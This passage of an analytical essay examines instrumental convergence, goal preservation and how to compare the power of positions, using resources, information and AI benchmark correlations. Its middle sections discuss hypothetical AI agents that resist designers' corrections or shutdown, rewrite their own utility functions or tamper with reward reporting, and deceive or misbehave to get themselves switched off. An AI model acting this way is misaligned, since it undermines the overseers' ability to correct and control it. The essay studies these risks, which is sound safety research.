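Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny an assumption of the usual argument for goal preservation, that an agent would be making a mistake if it gave up its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing ends for good reasons. Means-rationality places very few constraints on the ends themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of a madman who wants a nuclear war and knows that pressing a button will start one. Intending to press it makes him coherent in a sense, even if there is every reason not to press it.

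The thesis of instrumental convergence is meant to hold whatever an agent's ends are, so it relies only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality doesn't forbid abandoning a goal. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but the goal will disappear overnight unless Marian presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. Marian paints all day without pressing the button, and on the second day no longer wants a blue wall and stops. They argue that Marian never failed to take a required means to a current goal, because Marian worked towards the goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

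The obvious reply is that the mistake happens on the first day. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* points out that when Marian decides not to press the button, Marian still wants a blue wall and knows the wall won't be blue unless the button is pressed. Pressing it is therefore a necessary means to a goal Marian has at that moment.

Southan and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack the means to one's goal, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian throws away the brush, Marian will want a blue wall tomorrow and be unable to paint it, whereas if Marian loses the goal, Marian will no longer want a blue wall. The critic answers that means-rationality is about whether an agent takes the necessary means, and that the agent needn't still have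 the goal when the failure occurs.

The critic is right if Marian's goal is about the wall, which ends up unpainted in both cases. The exception makes sense if the goal is conditional, so that Marian wants the wall to be blue only for as long as Marian still wants it. People have some goals like that. For example, few people who plan to have pizza tomorrow would try to make sure they still want it. But Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments are about goals for how the world turns out, not conditional goals like these.

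Southan's replies to another commenter, Petr, show how much depends on this. Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it, but Ronya drops the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Petr counts the refusal as a failure, which Ronya would have avoided by keeping the goal. Southan doesn't, because by Tuesday eating cake is no longer Ronya's goal. On Southan's count, keeping and dropping the goal tie at zero failures, but they tie only if the agent counts failures. If Ronya counts successes, keeping the goal leads to one and dropping it leads to none, even if successes matter only while Ronya has the goal. An agent that wants to achieve things therefore still has a reason to keep its goals.

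Petr also objected that the argument fits only a very short-sighted agent. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, but the second also replaces the agent's goal of making paperclips with one of making cakes. An agent that considers only the next ten paperclips is indifferent, while one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make chooses the first. Southan replied that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because the argument is only that abandoning a goal isn't instrumentally irrational, not that agents will do so. Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually helps achieve it, and finds it plausible that AI systems will preserve their goals for other reasons, such as being built to resemble people in this respect.

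Comparing power doesn't require settling this dispute, because a position's value for a goal is measured with that goal held fixed. If the goal is a blue wall, having pressed the button scores 1 and not having pressed it scores 0, whether or not Marian was rational.

### Judging by present or future goals

A commenter suggested that the timing problem repeats a theorem from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). Southan disagreed because that theorem predicts that certain agents will change their goals. The theorem does clarify what kind of agent would change its goals.

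Everitt and colleagues consider an AI system that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether it types the command depends on which goal it uses to judge future outcomes and whether it predicts how the change will affect its behaviour.

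Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent earns an average reward of 0.6 per step while it is trying to win, but would earn only 0.1 after the change because it would no longer care about its moves. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10, so the totals are as follows.

| Agent | Goal used to judge the future | Foresees the effect on its behaviour | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
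|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | no | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the one it has now | no | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | the one it has now | yes | 6 | 1 |

The *hedonistic* agent changes its goal because it expects to be perfectly satisfied afterwards. Everitt and colleagues note that it would do so even if it foresaw the effect on its play. The *ignorant* agent is indifferent because it assumes it will keep playing as before, so it could damage itself by accident. Only the *realistic* agent has a reason not to use the command.

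No weighting of the two goals can reproduce the hedonistic agent's preference. Keeping the original goal is worth 6 when scored by winning at chess, and changing it is worth 1. Both are worth 10 when scored by the new goal, which gives everything a score of 1. Keeping the original goal therefore dominates. The hedonistic agent prefers to change because it scores keeping the goal by chess, which gives 6, and changing it by the new goal, which gives 10. This may describe well how some agents would choose, but it can't show that the changed agent has more power.

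Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal plan will make only harmless modifications, even if it can rewrite itself at any time. It may change its code, but every later version will choose actions that are optimal by the original goal. This guarantee covers only situations that the agent reaches. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, an agent wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to collect materials and then make the paperclips. If killing people couldn't increase the number of paperclips at the second step, the agent loses nothing by removing the ban on killing from its goal before that step. The new version would be more dangerous in other circumstances, but the agent doesn't expect to meet them.

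The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess system tampering with the program that reports its rewards. The theorem rules out changing the goal, but tampering changes the information that the goal depends on.

The drawback of a realistic agent is that it will also resist changes by its designers. If they gave it the wrong utility function, it will use that function to judge any correction and conclude that the correction makes things worse. It may even remove its own ability to learn better values, if learning them would change its utility function. Gallow similarly argues that an agent that tends to preserve its desires may not let people switch it off in order to change them.

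A hedonistic agent's interest in survival is less clear. Everitt and colleagues worry that, in the worst case, it would care only about staying in operation to enjoy its perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop. In the example, this would happen if shutdown scored 0, because the agent would then lose 10 by being switched off. If its new utility function also gave 1 to every moment after shutdown, it wouldn't care whether it kept running.

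### Agents that want to be switched off

Designers could also give a system a goal that favours shutdown from the start. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this would avoid some of the dangers of instrumental convergence, since such a system would not try to stay in operation. The goal could also act as a trip wire. A system that learned to bypass its controls would use that ability to shut itself down, which would alert its designers before it did anything worse.

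Such an agent prefers being off to running, but it may still benefit from resources while it runs. Suppose it can't reach its own off switch, and its chance of bringing about its shutdown is 0.8 with money and computing power and 0.2 without them. For all other goals, suppose the running agent scores 0.7 with these resources and 0.4 without them, and an agent that is already off scores 0.

| Position | Value for the shutdown goal | Value for other goals | Weight on the shutdown goal at which being off is equally good |
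|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1 | 0 | – |
| Running with resources | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| Running without resources | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 |

Giving more weight to the shutdown goal eventually puts being off ahead of both running positions, but it never puts running without resources ahead of running with them, because having the resources is better for both kinds of goal. An agent whose goal makes it indifferent to its own survival may therefore still have a reason to gain influence over the people who control the switch.

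Goldstein and Robinson discuss the objection that shutdown-seeking systems would deceive or threaten people until they turned them off, and argue that their proposal can overcome it. The risk depends largely on how easily the agent can get itself shut down. If it can switch itself off at any time, it scores almost 1 without any resources, and having more would add almost nothing. If its operators switch off only systems that misbehave, the agent has a reason to misbehave.

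## How often reversals arise for money and compute

Every example so far has at least one version in which changing the weights can reverse which position is more powerful, so we can't tell from them how common reversals are. Some pairs of positions have no reversal threshold, and others have one only at a weighting that hardly anyone would defend.

### Reversing a choice and reversing a position

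Gallow proves that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires make the first more rational and infinitely many others make the second more rational. Reversals therefore seem possible everywhere.

If the two acts have different consequences, some set of outcomes is more likely under the first act than under the second. An agent that values every outcome in that set at 1 and every other outcome at 0 will prefer the first act. Any other two numbers work as long as the first is higher, so infinitely many desires favor the first act. Exchanging the two acts in this proof shows that infinitely many desires also favor the second.

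An act gives each outcome a fixed chance, while a position lets the agent choose among several acts. Suppose one person has $100 and will buy a coat, and another has $60 and will buy shoes. Someone who wants shoes prefers the second person's purchase but needn't prefer the second person's position, because the $100 could buy shoes too. If one position offers everything another does and more, it is at least as good for every goal, and Gallow's result doesn't contradict this.

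The exception is a goal about the position itself. A monk who wants never to have owned more than $60 can't satisfy that goal by receiving $100 and giving $40 away. Gallow thinks that real decisions allow for such desires, and proves that, if they do, any available act is the single best one for infinitely many desires. So more money dominates less only if we exclude goals like the monk's.

We can also infer very little about how likely an agent is to choose an act from the fact that infinitely many desires favour it. Gallow shows that an agent with random desires and *n* available acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each one. This minimum is 25 per cent with three acts, but only about 0.2 per cent with ten.

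### When more money is never worse

For every ordinary goal, having more of a resource is at least as good as having less if three conditions hold. The owner can ignore any excess (free disposal), getting the excess didn't use up anything else the owner needed, and nobody reacts to it in a way that harms the owner.

Money usually meets the first condition, but savings limits for welfare benefits are an exception. Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for older and disabled people with little income, has for decades limited a single person's savings to $2,000, not counting things like their home. The full federal payment in 2026 is $994 a month. Someone who starts the month with $1,900 and receives the full payment has $2,894 to spend. Someone who starts with $2,100 gets no payment and so has $794 less. The person with smaller savings is in the better position for any goal that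 needs money that month, however those goals are weighted.

Someone just above the savings limit could have qualified by spending $100 on groceries a day earlier, so getting rid of the excess is nearly free for them. It is harder for someone far above the limit, because the programme can withhold payments from people who give their savings away to qualify. Even so, a person with $50,000 is usually better off than one with $1,900, since they can live on the money and claim the benefit when it runs low.

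The second condition fails more often. In Gallow's example of trying to become a billionaire, the money isn't worth the time, and the attempt might not succeed. Having a fortune is a different position from setting out to make one, and only having it plausibly dominates an ordinary life.

Suppose that making a fortune would take 20 of a person's remaining 40 years and has a 1 per cent chance of success. Some goals, such as bringing up children, need time, and score 1 with all 40 years free and 0.5 with only 20. Others, such as paying for a space telescope, score 1 with the fortune and 0 without it. Trying to get rich loses 0.5 on the first group and gains 0.01 on the second, so it gives more general power only if the second group has more than 98 per cent of the weight. If success were certain, the second group would need more than one third of the weight.

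People have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent system would face much lower costs. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good reply for costs like disliking the work, but it is less convincing for time. If a system could make the fortune in a week, it would lose much less time for pursuing its other goals, whatever they were.

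The third condition concerns other people. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, ran experiments that measured POWER on small grids. A commenter on the experiments described a buyer and a seller who would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a used car. The buyer can benefit from having fewer options. If the buyer makes a binding public promise to pay no more than $5,000, the seller's best move is to accept that price.

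A richer buyer can do better than a poorer one even when the seller charges the richer buyer more. Suppose a car seller knows that one buyer has $5,000 and another has $10,000, and charges them $5,000 and $7,500 for the same car. The richer buyer has $2,500 left, and the poorer one has nothing. Extra money leaves its owner worse off only if other people's reaction to it does more harm than the money does good, as when a known fortune attracts kidnappers.

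Such reactions may be most common for the most useful resources. In the two-agent experiments, Harris found that agents with unrelated goals tended to compete by default. Agents that planned further ahead also valued a smaller number of central positions. If nearly everyone can use money and computing power, nearly everyone has a reason to care who gets them.

### Whether these resources help with any end

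Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute help with any end, and accepts that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". The suggestion is stronger than the claim that extra resources do no harm.

Taken literally, the claim fails for any goal an agent is already certain to achieve. A person with $50 whose only goal is to eat a $3 sandwich gains nothing from another $1,000. It also fails for anything the resource can't affect, such as whether it rained yesterday. The weaker claim, that the resource helps with many goals and harms none, is much easier to defend. Compute fits the claim a little less well than money does, because many goals don't involve calculation. An owner who can rent out or sell computers can turn them into money for those goals, though usually at a discount.

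The difference between the two claims matters when getting the resource involves some loss or risk. If the stronger claim is true, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept some small loss or risk to get the resource. If only the weaker claim is true, some agents would accept none. Suppose that getting more money subtracts 0.01 on every goal and adds 0.2 on those that aren't yet satisfied. Getting more money is then worse for the satisfied goals, so it no longer dominates. But the comparison reverses only if the satisfied goals have more than 95 per cent of the weight, because the money still adds a net 0.19 on each of the others.

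Tarsney defends the idealisation by comparing it with the theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off, which is informative even though information is almost never free. This defence seems fair when one agent has far more resources than the other and the costs are small. The idealisation is a poor approximation when two agents have similar resources, because a small cost can then decide which is more powerful.

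### An exact result for information

Mathematicians know exactly when a reversal is possible for one resource, information. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell compared sources of information, such as medical tests, by how useful they are for making decisions. One source is a *garbling* of another if someone could reproduce its results by adding random errors to the other's results, without looking at the patient again. According to Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), one source is at least as good as another for every decision if and only if the second is a garbling of the first.

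Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a disease. A blood test is right for 90 per cent of ill patients and 90 per cent of healthy ones, and a swab is right for 70 per cent of each. Reversing a random quarter of the blood test's results would make it as accurate as the swab, because 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The swab is therefore a garbling of the blood test, and no doctor has a reason to prefer it if both are free.

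Now compare the blood test with a scan that detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 40 per cent of healthy patients. No way of adding errors turns either into the other. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed case cost *m*. The average cost per patient is then:

- blood test = 0.05*m* + 0.05
- scan = 0.2

The scan is better than the blood test if a missed case is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. The blood test's expected harm is 0.1 lower for a doctor who thinks the two errors are equally bad, while the scan's is 0.1 lower for one who thinks a missed case is five times as bad. If these are the only two goals, the reversal threshold is one half.

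*Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's standard "quite demanding" and develops a looser one. When there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, the looser standard ranks one source higher if it can make a person more confident of each possibility than the other source can. It doesn't rank these two tests either, because a positive blood test makes the doctor 90 per cent sure that the patient is ill, compared with 71 per cent for a positive scan, but only the scan can rule the disease out completely.

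More pairs of information sources can be ranked if fewer decisions count. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes a ranking based only on decisions where higher actions suit higher states, such as buying more heating oil for a colder winter. A source that is worse for some other decision can still be better for all of these. An observer who can rule out some goals may therefore find that one source dominates another where Blackwell's theorem allows a reversal.

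Free access to both tests also prevents a reversal, because observing two things is more informative than observing one of them, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes.

### A simple model of frequency

Most real comparisons are like the blood test and the scan, because people rarely differ in just one resource. One company may have more money, another more computers, and a third better engineers. We can estimate how often one position would dominate by treating its leads on different goals as random.

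Suppose there are *k* goals, and each is equally likely to favour either position, independently of the others. Each position is ahead on all *k* goals with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the chance that one of them dominates is 2¹⁻ᵏ. This is 25 per cent for three goals and about 0.2 per cent for ten.

This changes quickly if one position has an overall advantage. Suppose its lead on each goal is a fixed amount *d* plus independent, normally distributed variation, with *d* measured in standard deviations of that variation. Its chance of being ahead on one goal is then Φ(*d*), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*, and its chance of being ahead on all *k* goals is Φ(*d*)ᵏ.

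| Overall advantage | Chance of leading on all 10 goals | Chance of leading on all 100 goals | Share of goals that favour the other position | Weight those goals need for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 18% | almost 0 | 16% | 71% |
| 2 | 79% | 10% | 2.3% | 85% |
| 3 | 99% | 87% | 0.1% | 91% |

The last column applies the reversal threshold formula to the average leads. With an advantage of 1, for example, the stronger position leads by an average of 1.29 on the goals that favour it and trails by an average of 0.53 on the rest. The ranking therefore reverses when the rest carry more than 1.29/(1.29 + 0.53), or about 71 per cent, of the weight.

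With an advantage of 2 and a hundred goals, some weighting will reverse the comparison about 90 per cent of the time. But only about 2 per cent of all goals favour the weaker position, and they would need about 85 per cent of the weight to reverse the comparison. Whether a reversal is possible matters less as we consider more goals.

#### Correlated goals

The model so far takes the overall advantage as given. For two positions picked at random, its likely size depends on whether a position that is good for one goal tends to be good for the others. Suppose each lead is the sum of a part shared by all goals and a part specific to that goal, both normally distributed around zero. The correlation between goals is then the share of the total variance that comes from the shared part.

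| Correlation between goals | Typical size of the shared part, relative to the specific part | Chance that one position leads on all 10 goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 61% |

When the correlation is 0.5, the probability that one position is ahead on all ten goals is exactly 2/11. The first position is ahead on all ten if its shared lead is larger than its worst setback on any one goal. The shared lead and the ten setbacks are eleven independent draws from the same distribution, so the shared lead is the largest with probability 1/11, and the second position has the same chance of being ahead on all ten.

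Even with a correlation of 0.9, changing the weighting of goals can reverse which position is more powerful in 39 per cent of pairs. Many of these pairs are closely matched, so one position's general lead across goals is too small to outweigh the differences on particular goals.

### What benchmark scores suggest

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, give some evidence about the correlation if we treat models as positions and tests as goals. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks in a set covering academic questions, programming and paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A single general score predicted about 77 per cent of the variation in scores on the paid-work benchmarks.

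Part of this correlation exists because newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 in its own collection and warns that correlations tend to be higher between benchmarks that cover models with a wide range of release dates. In Zhu's data, adjusting for release date cut the main factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the sample is too small to rule out no change. Zhu also cites a study by Ryan Kearns in which adjusting for model size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. In the simple model, that would reduce the chance that one of two AI models leads on all ten tests from about 29 to 17 per cent. Reversals are therefore likely to be more common between two new models of similar size than between a new model and an old one.

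*BenchScope* (2026) comes closer to measuring reversals directly, using a large leaderboard with six benchmarks. Removing one benchmark, which amounts to giving it no weight, produced a ranking whose Kendall correlation with the original was 0.946. This correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so about 2.7 per cent of pairs reversed. Keeping only the four benchmarks that changed the ranking most would have reversed about 12 per cent.

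The top of the ranking was much less stable. When the researchers drew weights at random, the leading model changed in 38 per cent of trials, and 23 different models ranked first at least once. With weights close to equal, the leader still changed in 12 per cent of trials. The leader can change often even when few pairs reverse, because many models score nearly as well as the best ones.

Similarly, *ReLE* (2026) found that 65 per cent of 304 models moved substantially in rank between three weightings of their abilities. Most pairs of models may still have kept their order, because a model can move ten places by switching order with as few as ten of the other 303, or about 3 per cent.

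#### More training compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connect these scores to computing power. They give each of 179 models a single capability number and use it to predict the model's scores on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain an average of 81 per cent of the variation. Among models trained with the same methods, capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. By their average estimate, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to the capability number, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

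A higher capability number raises the predicted score on every benchmark that isn't already at its floor or ceiling. If one number described models perfectly, no weighting could put a less capable model ahead. But Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse on a test that uses images, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The capability numbers of the ten most capable models in their data were within about 0.2 of one another, so differences like these could easily change their order when the weighting changes.

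Compute is also only one influence on capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, though with wide uncertainty. At that rate, a developer with six times as much compute as a rival, but methods a year behind, would have no advantage in capability.

Models have done worse on a few tasks as training compute increased. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held in 2022 and 2023, collected eleven tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In one, the model had to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models more often gave the familiar ending. When other researchers tested models trained with about five times as much compute, performance kept falling on only four of the eleven.

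These exceptions apply to models, not to the people who own the computers. A developer with more compute can still train a small model and use it wherever the large one does worse, so the developer keeps the advantage if they know which model to use. Similarly, a model gains from extra reasoning time if it can stop at the right point.

#### Why the scores are correlated

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the common factor. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Epoch AI also found a weaker second pattern, typical of Claude models, in which a model is good at acting as an agent but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this slight evidence for the second explanation.

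Both explanations predict high correlations on existing benchmarks, but they make different predictions about goals that nobody has trained models to serve. If there is one underlying ability, the model that leads on the benchmarks will probably lead on those goals too. If developers improve each ability separately, benchmark results give little evidence about which model will lead on those goals.

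The correlation may also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the main factor explained 92 per cent of the variation in four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived. The second figure is weak evidence of a decline because it comes from only four models. Zhu's larger, more recent sample still has a strong common factor.

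### From benchmarks to goals in the world

The closest comparison for money may be between countries. The Human Development Index combines income, health and education, and richer countries tend to do better on all three. *Rank robustness of composite indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2009) shows that some country rankings in the index hold under any weights, while others are fragile. Their later work, *Composite Indices*, links the number of robust comparisons to the correlation between an index's components. With two components and no ties, the Kendall correlation determines this number exactly. If the correlation is 0.6, one country is ahead on both components in 80 per cent of pairs.

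Income may rise alongside health because money pays for doctors, because healthy people earn more, or because good government helps with both. Giving a country more money would improve its health only in the first case. The correlation shows how often richer countries also lead on other measures, not how much power the money itself gives them.

Benchmarks are a similarly flawed guide to compute, and they cover a narrow range of goals. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, that many benchmarks are unrealistic, and that the scores leave out speed and price. Someone with a fixed budget could be better off with a cheaper model even if it scores lower on every test.

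Benchmarks also measure only things that developers want models to do well, which makes positive correlations more likely. People have other goals that more compute can make harder to achieve, such as keeping electricity use down or preventing any one company from becoming too powerful. A company that has bought computers can switch them off to save electricity, but it may have to give them up to reassure its rivals. An average of benchmark scores doesn't show how much weight such goals should get.
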